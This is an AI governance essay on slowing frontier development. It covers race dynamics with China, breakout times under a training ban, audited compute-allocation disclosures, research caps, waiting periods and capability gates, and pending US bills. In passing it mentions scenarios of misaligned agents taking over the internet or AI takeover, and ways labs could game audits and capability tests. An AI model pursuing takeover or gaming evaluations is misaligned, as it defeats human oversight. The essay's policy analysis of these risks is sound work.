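| American pace | Chinese pace | Months until the lead is gone | Delay to the American frontier by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted | Normal | 6 | 6 months |
| Half | Normal | 12 | 6 months |
| Half | Three quarters of normal | 24 | 12 months |
| Half | Five eighths of normal | 48 | 24 months |

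If China keeps its normal pace, the United States can delay its frontier by six months before it loses the lead, whether by halting or slowing down. Any longer delay requires China to slow down too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. With a six-month lead and American labs working at half speed, Chinese progress would have to slow by a quarter to allow one extra year and by three eighths to allow two.

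How a follower can respond to a leader's slowdown depends on which input limits the follower. Chinese labs are short of chips, so they can't speed up much when American labs slow down, and the American lead is fairly secure while that shortage lasts. But a slowdown could ease the shortage, because if American labs needed fewer chips, cloud companies would have chips to spare and a strong reason to sell or rent them abroad. To slow its labs without losing the lead, a government therefore has to keep its export controls and probably enforce them more strictly.

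If power became the limit for both countries, the lead would be much less secure, because China can add generating capacity faster. A shortage of capital would also favor China, where the state funds AI.

The same arithmetic applies between American labs, whose leads over each other are probably shorter than six months. A single lab can therefore delay for much less time than the country as a whole before losing its lead.

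### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how many precautions a leader can take without losing such a race. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

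A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To draw level, the second team must cut its safety to Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth s − Δ to it, where s is the leader's safety level. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to cut corners as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to:

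leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5.

The average danger depends on how many teams are racing and what they know. The table shows the results of the model's formulas when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

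| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | Chance of disaster if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The direction of each effect is more useful than these percentages, which are not forecasts because the capability scale is arbitrary and the model has a single race with a single winner. Enmity and extra competitors generally increase the danger, and so does knowing how close the rivals are.

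The effect of knowledge complicates the case for inspections, because an inspector who counts a rival's chips also learns how close that rival is. But the model describes teams without an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could let them move away from this race to the bottom. Under an agreement, inspectors need to know whether a developer has kept to the limit, but they don't need to pass on how good its models are.

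In the model, danger is also lower when a team gains little by cutting corners. A lab that spends 10 percent of its compute on safety work and then drops all of it has 11 percent more compute for everything else. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, that much extra training compute is worth about 12 days of normal progress, though it would also speed up research a little. If the lab instead skips a three-month testing period, it gains up to three months. Labs in a close race are therefore tempted mostly to shorten testing, and a rule that protects testing time for every lab would reduce that temptation more than a rule about safety budgets.

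### Three questions for judging a pause

Whether a particular pause could hold depends on whose consent it needs, how quickly a defector could break out, and whether the others would detect a breach in time to respond. These factors depend on which input the defector is missing.

| What a defector lacks | Whose consent the pause needs | Breakout time | What would give a breach away |
|---|---|---|---|
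| Chips and the fabs to make them | The few governments that supply chips and chipmaking machines | Years | Purchases of machines, new fabs |
| Power and sites | Many utilities, local authorities and host countries | One to three years | Permits, satellite images, turbine orders |
| Capital | Investors everywhere, including state funds | Months to years, depending on who steps in | Company filings, but little if a state pays |
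| Nothing, because it has idle chips or can reassign busy ones | Everyone who owns a large cluster | Weeks to months | Inspectors or staff inside the data center |

Consent to a pause is easiest to get for new chips, because the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could together stop almost all production of advanced AI chips. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the sale of a $400 million lithography machine is much easier to trace than the sale of a $40,000 chip. A country that wanted to build its own machines would first have to develop advanced optics and lasers, and outsiders could monitor those industries too. A pause that covered chips already in use would need the consent of their owners, or of governments willing to compel those owners.

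American labs would have trouble agreeing to a pause on their own, because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. According to an article in the legal publication Lawfare, a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, but it is also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. A government order would largely remove that problem. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the US government could already impose a pause with little preparation.

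Breakout time depends heavily on what happens to existing chips. MIRI's draft says that if countries decommissioned the chips and the supply chain behind them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. It nevertheless leaves chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, and accepts a shorter breakout time in return. That makes inspections matter much more. A pause holds only if

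breakout time > time to notice a breach + time to respond

### A ban on runs above 10²⁶ operations

Suppose the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations from January 2027. Chip owners keep all their chips and can use them to serve customers. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is roughly at today's frontier.

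The United States and China would both have to agree to the ban, and each would have to make a handful of companies comply. Other countries would matter later because, according to MIRI's draft, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years without global enforcement. The countries that supply chips could lengthen that time by refusing to sell them to anyone outside the agreement.

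To estimate the breakout time, we can count a defector as meaningfully ahead once it finishes a run of 10²⁷ operations, ten times the limit. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, ten times as much compute is worth about eight months of normal progress. A gigawatt of new chips is equivalent to about a million H100s, and 750 H100s can do about 10²⁵ operations in a year. A lab that moved 1 GW of chips from serving customers to a banned run would therefore finish it in about 27 days.

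The last two columns show how many days would be left to stop the run before it finished, assuming the other side needs 14 days to respond. With inspections every three months, a breach can go unnoticed for up to 90 days. Evaluators who work inside the company might notice it within three days.

| Compute moved to the banned run | Days to finish | Days left with quarterly inspections | Days left with resident evaluators |
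|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 GW | 274 | 170 | 257 |
| 0.5 GW | 55 | −49 | 38 |
| 1 GW | 27 | −77 | 10 |
| 3 GW | 9 | −95 | −8 |

Quarterly inspections are too slow for any developer that can redirect half a gigawatt of compute. Resident evaluators are fast enough up to about 1.6 GW, but OpenAI and Anthropic probably each have several times that. The ban as written would therefore fail against the largest developers, even with resident evaluators.

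The real margins would be somewhat wider. A lab needs time to prepare a large run, and afterward to train the model further with rewards and test it. Customers would also notice, because compute is sold out and a lab that took back 3 GW would have to turn many of them away. But a defector could do much of the preparation in advance with runs below the limit.

The breakout times also differ between the two countries. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100s' worth of compute at the end of 2025. If Beijing used a quarter of that for one run, it would reach 10²⁷ operations in 55 days, but 10²⁸ would take a year and a half. An American lab with 3 GW could reach 10²⁸ in three months. If an agreement broke down, it would therefore hurt China more than the United States. That gives Beijing good reason to insist on its own inspectors in American data centers, though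 most of the debate in Washington so far has been about whether China would cheat.

If one government openly leaves a deal, the others don't have to detect the breach, and all that matters is how quickly they can catch up. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, another essay on LessWrong, describes the collapse of a deal as a larger and more neglected danger than covert projects. It suggests preparing in advance to make arms control for compute easier if the deal fails, and calls one version of this "mutually assured compute destruction". The aim is presumably that neither side can expect to keep a large stock of working chips after it leaves.

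Two changes would make the ban much stronger. The agreement could require owners to keep large clusters in facilities where monitors can see immediately when a job switches from serving customers to training, as MIRI's draft proposes. It could also limit how much compute any one developer controls. In the example, a developer limited to 0.1 GW would need nine months to finish the banned run, so quarterly inspections would be enough to catch it. This limit would take away most of every leading American lab's compute, so it is hard to imagine Washington accepting it now.

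### The positions on pausing and pacing

Most people who want AI to slow down are not asking for an immediate halt. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes this as a request for the means to slow down if necessary. The signatories' main worry is that labs may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress by an unpredictable amount.

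In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for starting to slow down now. A pause made little sense in 2023, Amodei argues, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Current models are good enough to study and, in Amodei's view, dangerous enough that they need to be studied. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

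The September essay proposes three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, which Anthropic has already begun to do. Then democratic countries and their AI companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, they try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

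Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls on it, and these aims partly conflict. The controls make it safer for the United States to slow down because they keep Chinese labs short of chips. But they also give Beijing less to lose if there is no agreement, since Washington is already withholding what Chinese labs most want. Beijing might well ask for chips in return for accepting limits. The United States could offer something else, such as access to safety research or verified limits on its own labs, which have far more compute to misuse.

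The AI Futures Project thinks the United States can start slowing AI development without waiting for China. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American labs also slows Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. They would begin with domestic rules, possibly including a temporary pause, and move to an international agreement as early as possible.

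This argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate. By the table above, Chinese progress would have to slow by a quarter for a six-month lead to cover a one-year delay. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, so some effect is likely. It would probably be small at first, because they could still copy the best models already released, and it would fade if they did more of their own research as they caught up.

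MIRI considers pacing insufficient. Its draft agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, monitor runs above 10²², restrict research on better algorithms, and keep the limits in place until researchers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and could sanction countries that refused to join, or if necessary disrupt their AI projects. MIRI accepts that the United States would give up its technological lead and that the political will does not exist yet. It argues that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies sacrifices of that size.

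Because training limits become less effective as algorithms improve, a long pause has to cover research, as MIRI says, but this is the weakest part of its plan. MIRI expects that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research and that interviews and whistleblowers would expose most violations. That may work for researchers at known labs, but an idea for a better algorithm is much easier to hide than a data center. MIRI says that leaders may someday have to choose between trusting the agreement and building superintelligence before a secret project does.

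*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* summarizes and criticizes the case against a pause made by Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy. Leicht thinks conditions are unusually good now because few spare chips have built up, several developers share the frontier, and liberal democracies control the supply chain. He worries that development might restart under worse conditions after a pause, and he doubts that centrist politicians will ever support one. The reply objects that Leicht treats the odds of a good outcome as fixed, although people could use a pause to improve them.

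A pause on training would undo Leicht's first condition, because it would create an overhang of chips. But Western control of the supply chain would probably last through a pause of a year or two, because fabs and lithography machines take so long to build. It probably would not last a decade, which is a better argument against MIRI's plan than against Amodei's.

Others want to protect the American lead rather than use it to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes that lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. IFP also recommends extending the lead, partly to gain time, but it wants the government to fund research on verification too, which keeps a later agreement possible. A larger lead would also make a future slowdown easier, provided that someone is willing to use the lead that way.

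### What governments have done

The White House has so far relied on companies to restrain themselves. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised the same day not to "stifle" the technology. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented the accord as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

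The accord does not limit training, so a company cannot breach it by moving too fast. It could still help with a later limit. Anthropic already has evaluators inside the company, and if the other signatories follow, inspectors would be in place at most of the American labs capable of breaking out within weeks.

Talks between the United States and China have moved faster than many people expected, but they have not addressed the pace of development. The two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start talks on AI safety (Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The first took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for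 reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline.

In November, Bessent said the US and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

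Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that competition over AI would not affect this agreement. The Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls three days earlier. So the United States is already following part of Amodei's plan by talking to China about safety while keeping chips from it, but without the slowdown that Amodei wants the US lead to make possible.

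The incident channel could help a pause hold by giving each government a way to ask about a suspicious training run before assuming the worst, but it is currently too vague for that. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who will staff it or what happens after an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could agree there on what counts as a serious incident and how quickly each side must report it, without either country having to slow down.

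## Writing rules that work whichever input binds

Between March and October 2026, the main shortage in American AI seemed to move from chips to power, at least at Amazon. Congress rarely passes a law in seven months, so by the time a rule takes effect, the input it targets may no longer be scarce.

Suppose a company runs 1.0 GW of compute and uses 66 percent of it for capabilities research. In three of the cases below, one input supports only 1.0 GW and the other two would support 1.5 GW each. In the last case, all three would support 1.5 GW, but the company has no profitable use for more than 1.0 GW. The table shows how much each rule cuts the compute for capabilities research, assuming the company spreads any loss evenly across its work.

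| Rule | Chips bind | Power binds | Capital binds | Nothing physical binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent fewer chips | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 percent less power | 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 percent less money | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Capabilities research at most 20 percent of compute | 70% | 70% | 70% | 55–70% |

The limit on research compute is a little weaker in the last case because the company can add compute for customers until it runs 1.5 GW, which raises its research allowance from 0.2 to 0.3 GW. The table probably makes cuts to inputs look more effective than they are, because a company that loses a fifth of its compute can take most of the loss from the compute that serves customers and continue its research.

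### What a rule can attach to

| What the rule attaches to | If the scarce input changes | If algorithms improve | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, power or money | It may lose all force | It weakens, since each unit does more | Other inputs or suppliers |
| Size of a training run | Little changes | It weakens quickly | Smaller runs, with more work afterward |
| The company | Little changes | It still covers large firms but misses newcomers | Partners and subsidiaries |
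| Division of compute | Little changes | It weakens, since the permitted share does more | Relabeled work, or compute elsewhere |
| Age of the models used for research | Little changes | It holds back more progress | Another company's newer model |
| Measured capability | Little changes | It keeps up | Gaming the test |
| Assessed risk | Little changes | It keeps up if the assessors do | Persuading the assessors |

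Rules on chips, power and money are still useful where a shortage is likely to last, as the Chinese chip shortage probably will through 2027. Governments also have the legal powers to use them already. For American labs, whose shortages shift from one input to another, the rules in the other rows look more promising, but they require access to information inside the company.

### Thresholds on training compute

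Lawmakers often decide which models to regulate by counting the operations used to train them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's December statement puts most of Anthropic's 2026 models below that threshold.

Whether SB 53 covers a model depends partly on which training compute counts. The law adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, so a developer that counts only the original run will get a lower total. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the training compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. An agency that relied on those estimates could mistakenly believe the law covered models that were below the compute threshold.

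The problem gets worse with time. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, a run that matches the capability of today's 10²⁶ model soon becomes cheap:

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s running for a year | Rent at $2.40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 7,500 | $158 million |
| 1 | 1.7×10²⁵ | 1,250 | $26 million |
| 2 | 2.8×10²⁴ | 210 | $4.4 million |
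| 3 | 4.6×10²³ | 35 | $0.7 million |

Slower estimates lead to the same result a little later. CNAS projected in an older report that the cost of reaching a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, counting better hardware as well as better algorithms. That is roughly fourfold a year, which would cut $158 million to $10 million in two years.

If an agency leaves the threshold unchanged, the law gradually stops covering models as capable as those it was written for. Repeatedly lowering the threshold would eventually extend the law to any firm with a few million dollars, including many that pose no danger and that inspectors could not find.

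A count of training operations also leaves out the compute a model uses once it is running. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a shift toward that kind of compute could have profound effects on governance, which depend on how developers use it. A developer might use it to give customers better answers or to help train the next model inside the lab. In both cases, capability can rise while the training count stays the same.

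I would keep these thresholds, but only to decide who has to report. They are a convenient first filter because a developer knows before a run starts whether it will cross one. They are a poor way to limit how capable models become.

### Rules on companies

A rule can cover any company whose yearly spending on AI compute passes a set amount, whichever input is scarce. A threshold of $1 billion would include Anthropic, which spent $9.7 billion on research computing in half a year. The rule would apply to the company's experiments and unreleased models as well as its products. SB 53 partly takes this approach by requiring developers to publish a safety framework if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained at least one model above its compute threshold.

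A rule that applies only to the leading companies doesn't cover newcomers. As costs fall, a small firm will eventually match what only the largest companies can do today. But it will do so later, and a rule on the leaders gives everyone else more time to prepare.

### Disclosing and reallocating compute

The most detailed plan for limiting how companies divide their compute comes from the AI Futures Project. Larsen and Dean propose that each company publish a regular, audited account of what its chips are doing, which they call a Verified Compute Allocation Disclosure, and then move compute away from work on stronger models. The account has four steps:

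1. **Logging.** The company keeps a database of everything its chips do, in chip-hours. Each entry records the type of work, who started it, the kind of chip and the time. Research jobs also need their code and datasets, with a pointer to any AI agent that launched them. When a finished model is running, the log shows which model it is, how much text it processed and whether that text will feed into training.
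2. **Classification.** The company converts its different chips to one unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and staff then separate capabilities work from everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models and running models to help with any of these. Work that serves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities.
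3. **Disclosure.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the split, its method, its likely error and short descriptions of around 30 other projects, picked at random in proportion to their compute.
4. **Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the account.

The random sample could work well against large frauds. If a tenth of the compute labeled as other work went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project 96 percent of the time. If only a fiftieth did, the chance of including one would be 45 percent for one report and 91 percent over four. This assumes a reader can recognize a mislabeled project from its description, which a clever researcher could make difficult.

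Companies would at first publish the account in their SB 53 frameworks. Larsen and Dean want companies to move it as soon as possible to financial reports or another channel where a false statement carries real liability.

Their example shows what a large reallocation would look like:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
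| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Total capabilities work falls from 66 to 20 percent. About 32 of those 46 percentage points go to serving customers, so the company would earn more from the same chips.

Larsen and Dean's rough estimate of a year's delay assumes a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027. We can check it by asking how long the growth of a lab's total compute takes to cancel the cut:

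years until research compute is back where it was = ln(old share ÷ cap) ÷ ln(yearly growth of total compute)

If a cap cuts the research share of a lab's compute from 66 percent to 15, the lab's research compute returns to its old level after 13 months if total compute grows fourfold a year, 16 months if it grows threefold and 23 months if it grows 2.2-fold. The cap sets research compute back by about that long, so a delay of a year is in the right range. A fixed percentage therefore holds a fast-growing lab below today's level for little more than a year. Larsen and Dean think the extra year would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover by AI, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

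### How a company could get around it

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, accepts that compute limits are easy to measure and agree to, but objects that they seem fairly easy to game. Larsen and Dean largely concede this, saying their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They think more auditing could cut the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percentage points of a company's total compute, a company reporting that it is at the 15 percent cap might be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the cap allows.

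Misclassification is one of the two attacks Westover and Sheffield worry about most, since staff can drift into it without anyone deciding to lie. They therefore prefer a definition that wrongly counts some harmless work as capabilities work over one that misses real capabilities work. They also ignore work that needs very little compute. That is sensible for an auditor, but they don't count a good idea tested on a few chips.

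Lifland and colleagues would avoid part of the argument over definitions by requiring a company to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. Auditors would not have to decide whether the research is really about safety, because a company gains little from capabilities work that it has to share with its rivals.

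The other serious attack is to do the work on compute that the account doesn't cover. A lab could rent chips through a partner, or let a customer do AI research on its released models and bring the results back. Auditors would need to know about all the company's contracts as well as its chips.

There is also a loophole that depends on which input binds. Larsen and Dean include idle compute in their percentages, and they count racks that have not started work as idle. A company waiting for power could therefore enlarge its research allowance by buying chips it can't yet power. A company with chips for 1.2 GW and power for 1.0 GW could use 15 percent of the larger figure for research, or 0.18 GW, which is 18 percent of the compute it runs. Calculating the cap on running compute only would close the loophole.

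It may also matter whether the compute for safety work comes from customers or from capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that can take it from either. Taking it from customers early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent under one assumption about the danger, and from 25 to 14 percent under another. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research, so slowing down adds little in this model. But the model assumes that compute used for safety research produces knowledge that makes AI less dangerous. If safety research runs into problems that more compute can't solve, slowing down helps much more, and Larsen and Dean's emphasis looks better.

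### Safety gates

Leicht would start with limits on inputs, then add safety gates, which hold back further development until a company has met a safety standard, and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. The order seems right to me, because companies can count their chips now, while gates need tests that evaluators trust and speed limits need an agreed measure of progress. Leicht also warns that if nobody prepares such rules, politicians frightened by the speed of AI will turn to blunt ones, such as shutting down a lab or banning new models.

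A gate can depend on measured capability. Under IFP's "if-then" rule, a company that crosses a threshold in automating AI research would have to move resources from that work to other uses, such as serving customers. The rule costs companies nothing until then, which should make it easier to pass. If the test is sound, the rule works whichever input binds and doesn't become less effective as algorithms improve.

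Tests are the weak point because companies may be able to game them. Pachocki's proposal relies partly on perplexity, a form of pretraining loss where lower is better. Larsen and colleagues note that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. That trick would be obvious, but if a company changed how it splits text into pieces or trained toward a different goal, it might be unclear whether it was cheating. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and try to draw out hidden abilities. They still support the proposal because companies could amend a flawed standard once they had one.

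A gate can also depend on assessed risk, which is closer to what people care about. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a limit of 1 percent existential risk a month, with independent assessors judging each company. A lab would then have a reason to use a safer algorithm even if it were ten times less efficient. They consider this the ideal system if someone could run it well, but because the judgments are subjective, it is the system a careless or malicious government could most easily abuse. A limit of 1 percent a month also adds up to about 11 percent a year, which few people would accept if it were stated as a yearly figure.

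Gates still require compute accounts. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company that fails a gate has to stop doing something, and inspectors can't confirm that it has stopped if they can't see all its chips.

### Speed limits and Anthropic's experiment

Dario Amodei's November essay proposes a waiting period to prevent AI models from building their own successors, generation after generation, before people understand what they are doing. A company that trains a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

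Anthropic has started with a shorter version. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research that makes later models more capable, though its safety and security teams may use it. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that the company is moving over 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, and that Amodei describes these steps as experiments. Research also needs the staff being moved, and a cap on compute would not have affected them.

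Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of its commercial cost, but its effect on capabilities may be small. The AI Futures Project modeled these measures, as Lifland (2026) describes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
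| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Pretraining six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The pretraining delay has little effect in the model because research continues in the meantime and the late run starts with better methods. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The waiting periods have a larger effect because each generation of models has to wait before it can help develop the next. These results rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and the medians come from very wide distributions. If companies could release ten small upgrades that each fell short of "significantly greater", the real delay would be much smaller.

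A waiting period has an advantage over every limit on compute because the same 60 days hold back more progress when progress speeds up, whereas a threshold in operations lets more through. Lifland and colleagues had earlier suggested a wait of perhaps nine months.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge caps on research compute to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would use both, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has longer-lasting benefits. If one were much easier to pass, they would push for that one.

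### The bills in Congress

None of these rules is federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. But approval at release comes late, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Amodei wants companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and wants the government to be able to block those steps too.

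The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the only one of the three that would let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 15-fold over those 18 months.

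Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, so the bills may change soon. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and does not want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and would let federal law override the states only on ordinary matters such as deepfakes or content labels. State laws would at least keep some rules in force during those 18 months.

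### One package in four worlds

Here is a package that an American government could build mostly from pieces that already exist or have detailed drafts:

1. Chip export controls stay in place.
2. New sites above 100 MW get a fast grid connection only if any frontier developer using them has a certificate of outside safety testing.
3. Companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI compute publish audited accounts of it every two weeks.
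4. Those companies may use at most 20 percent of their running compute for capabilities research, and never more than a fixed number of H100-equivalents.
5. A new frontier model waits 60 days before it can help to build another.
6. A model that passes a set capability score can't go further until outside evaluators approve its safeguards.

| Rule | Chips bind | Power binds | Capital binds | Nothing physical binds |
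|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Strong | Delayed while idle chips last | Weak, since the buyer can't afford more | Weak |
| Grid certificate | Weak | Strong, but only for new sites | Weak, unless lenders ask for it | Weak |
| Compute accounts | Work | Work, and show idle racks | Work, and show cuts to safety research | Work |
| Research cap | Works | Works | Works, and brings in revenue from customers | The share is weak, but the fixed amount holds |
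| 60-day wait | Works | Works | Works, under pressure to shorten it | Works, and matters more |
| Capability gate | Works | Works | Works, under pressure to approve quickly | Works, and matters more |

When money is short, the research cap is easier for a company to accept than it might seem. Most of Anthropic's computing bill goes to research, and under a cap the company could sell some of that computing capacity if customers wanted it.

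The last column is the hardest to write rules for. If no physical input holds a lab back, its progress depends mostly on ideas, and AI models may supply more and more of them. Export controls and grid certificates would then have little effect on the lab, so regulators would have to rely mostly on the wait and the gate.

The cap, the wait and the gate all depend on auditors knowing where the company's compute is and what it is used for. A lab that hides a large cluster can escape all three, so I would fund the accounts first. The accounts also take time to build, and companies could start them now without waiting for Congress.

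The domestic rules don't apply to Chinese labs, so the package relies on export controls for them. Those controls work as long as chips are what limits those labs. If Huawei solved its memory problem, a different input would limit them, and the American rules would start to shrink the American lead unless Beijing agreed to similar rules.

### When to rewrite the rules

A review once a year would be too slow when the main shortage can move within months. The agency could review its rules every six months, and sooner if one of these signs appears:

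| Sign | What it suggests | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Most new frontier models fall below the training threshold | The number is out of date | Cover companies by spending instead |
| Companies report research shares well below the cap | The cap no longer restricts them | Lower the share or the fixed amount |
| Idle compute rises well above its usual level | Power has become the scarcer input | Expect chip rules to act late, and check that idle racks don't count toward the cap |
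| Smuggled chips sell in China for close to the official price | Chips are no longer scarce there, or the controls leak badly | Look for the new shortage before tightening |
| Companies stop applying for the fast grid connection | They have other sources of power | Move the testing condition to the company |
| Spending on outside computing jumps | Research may be moving off the books | Extend the audit to partners |
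| Measured capability keeps rising at its old pace | The limits are missing the real source of progress | Lengthen the wait or lower the gate |

Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. For example, idle compute also rises when a large building opens before its racks are running, so a single fortnight's figure is weak evidence. Two or three signs together, or one that lasts for several reports, would be a good reason to act.

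Someone also needs the authority to act. Leicht points out that legislating becomes difficult once new models arrive faster than bills pass. Congress could write a range into law and let an agency set the values within it. For example, the statute could allow a research cap of 5 to 30 percent and a wait of 30 to 270 days.

The rule should also specify what happens if the agency does nothing. If a limit lapses unless officials renew it, a company that dislikes it only has to delay the renewal. If the limit tightens on a fixed schedule unless officials relax it, the company has a reason to bring them evidence that its models are safe. An understaffed agency might let the limit tighten too far, so the schedule should stop at the strict end of the range.
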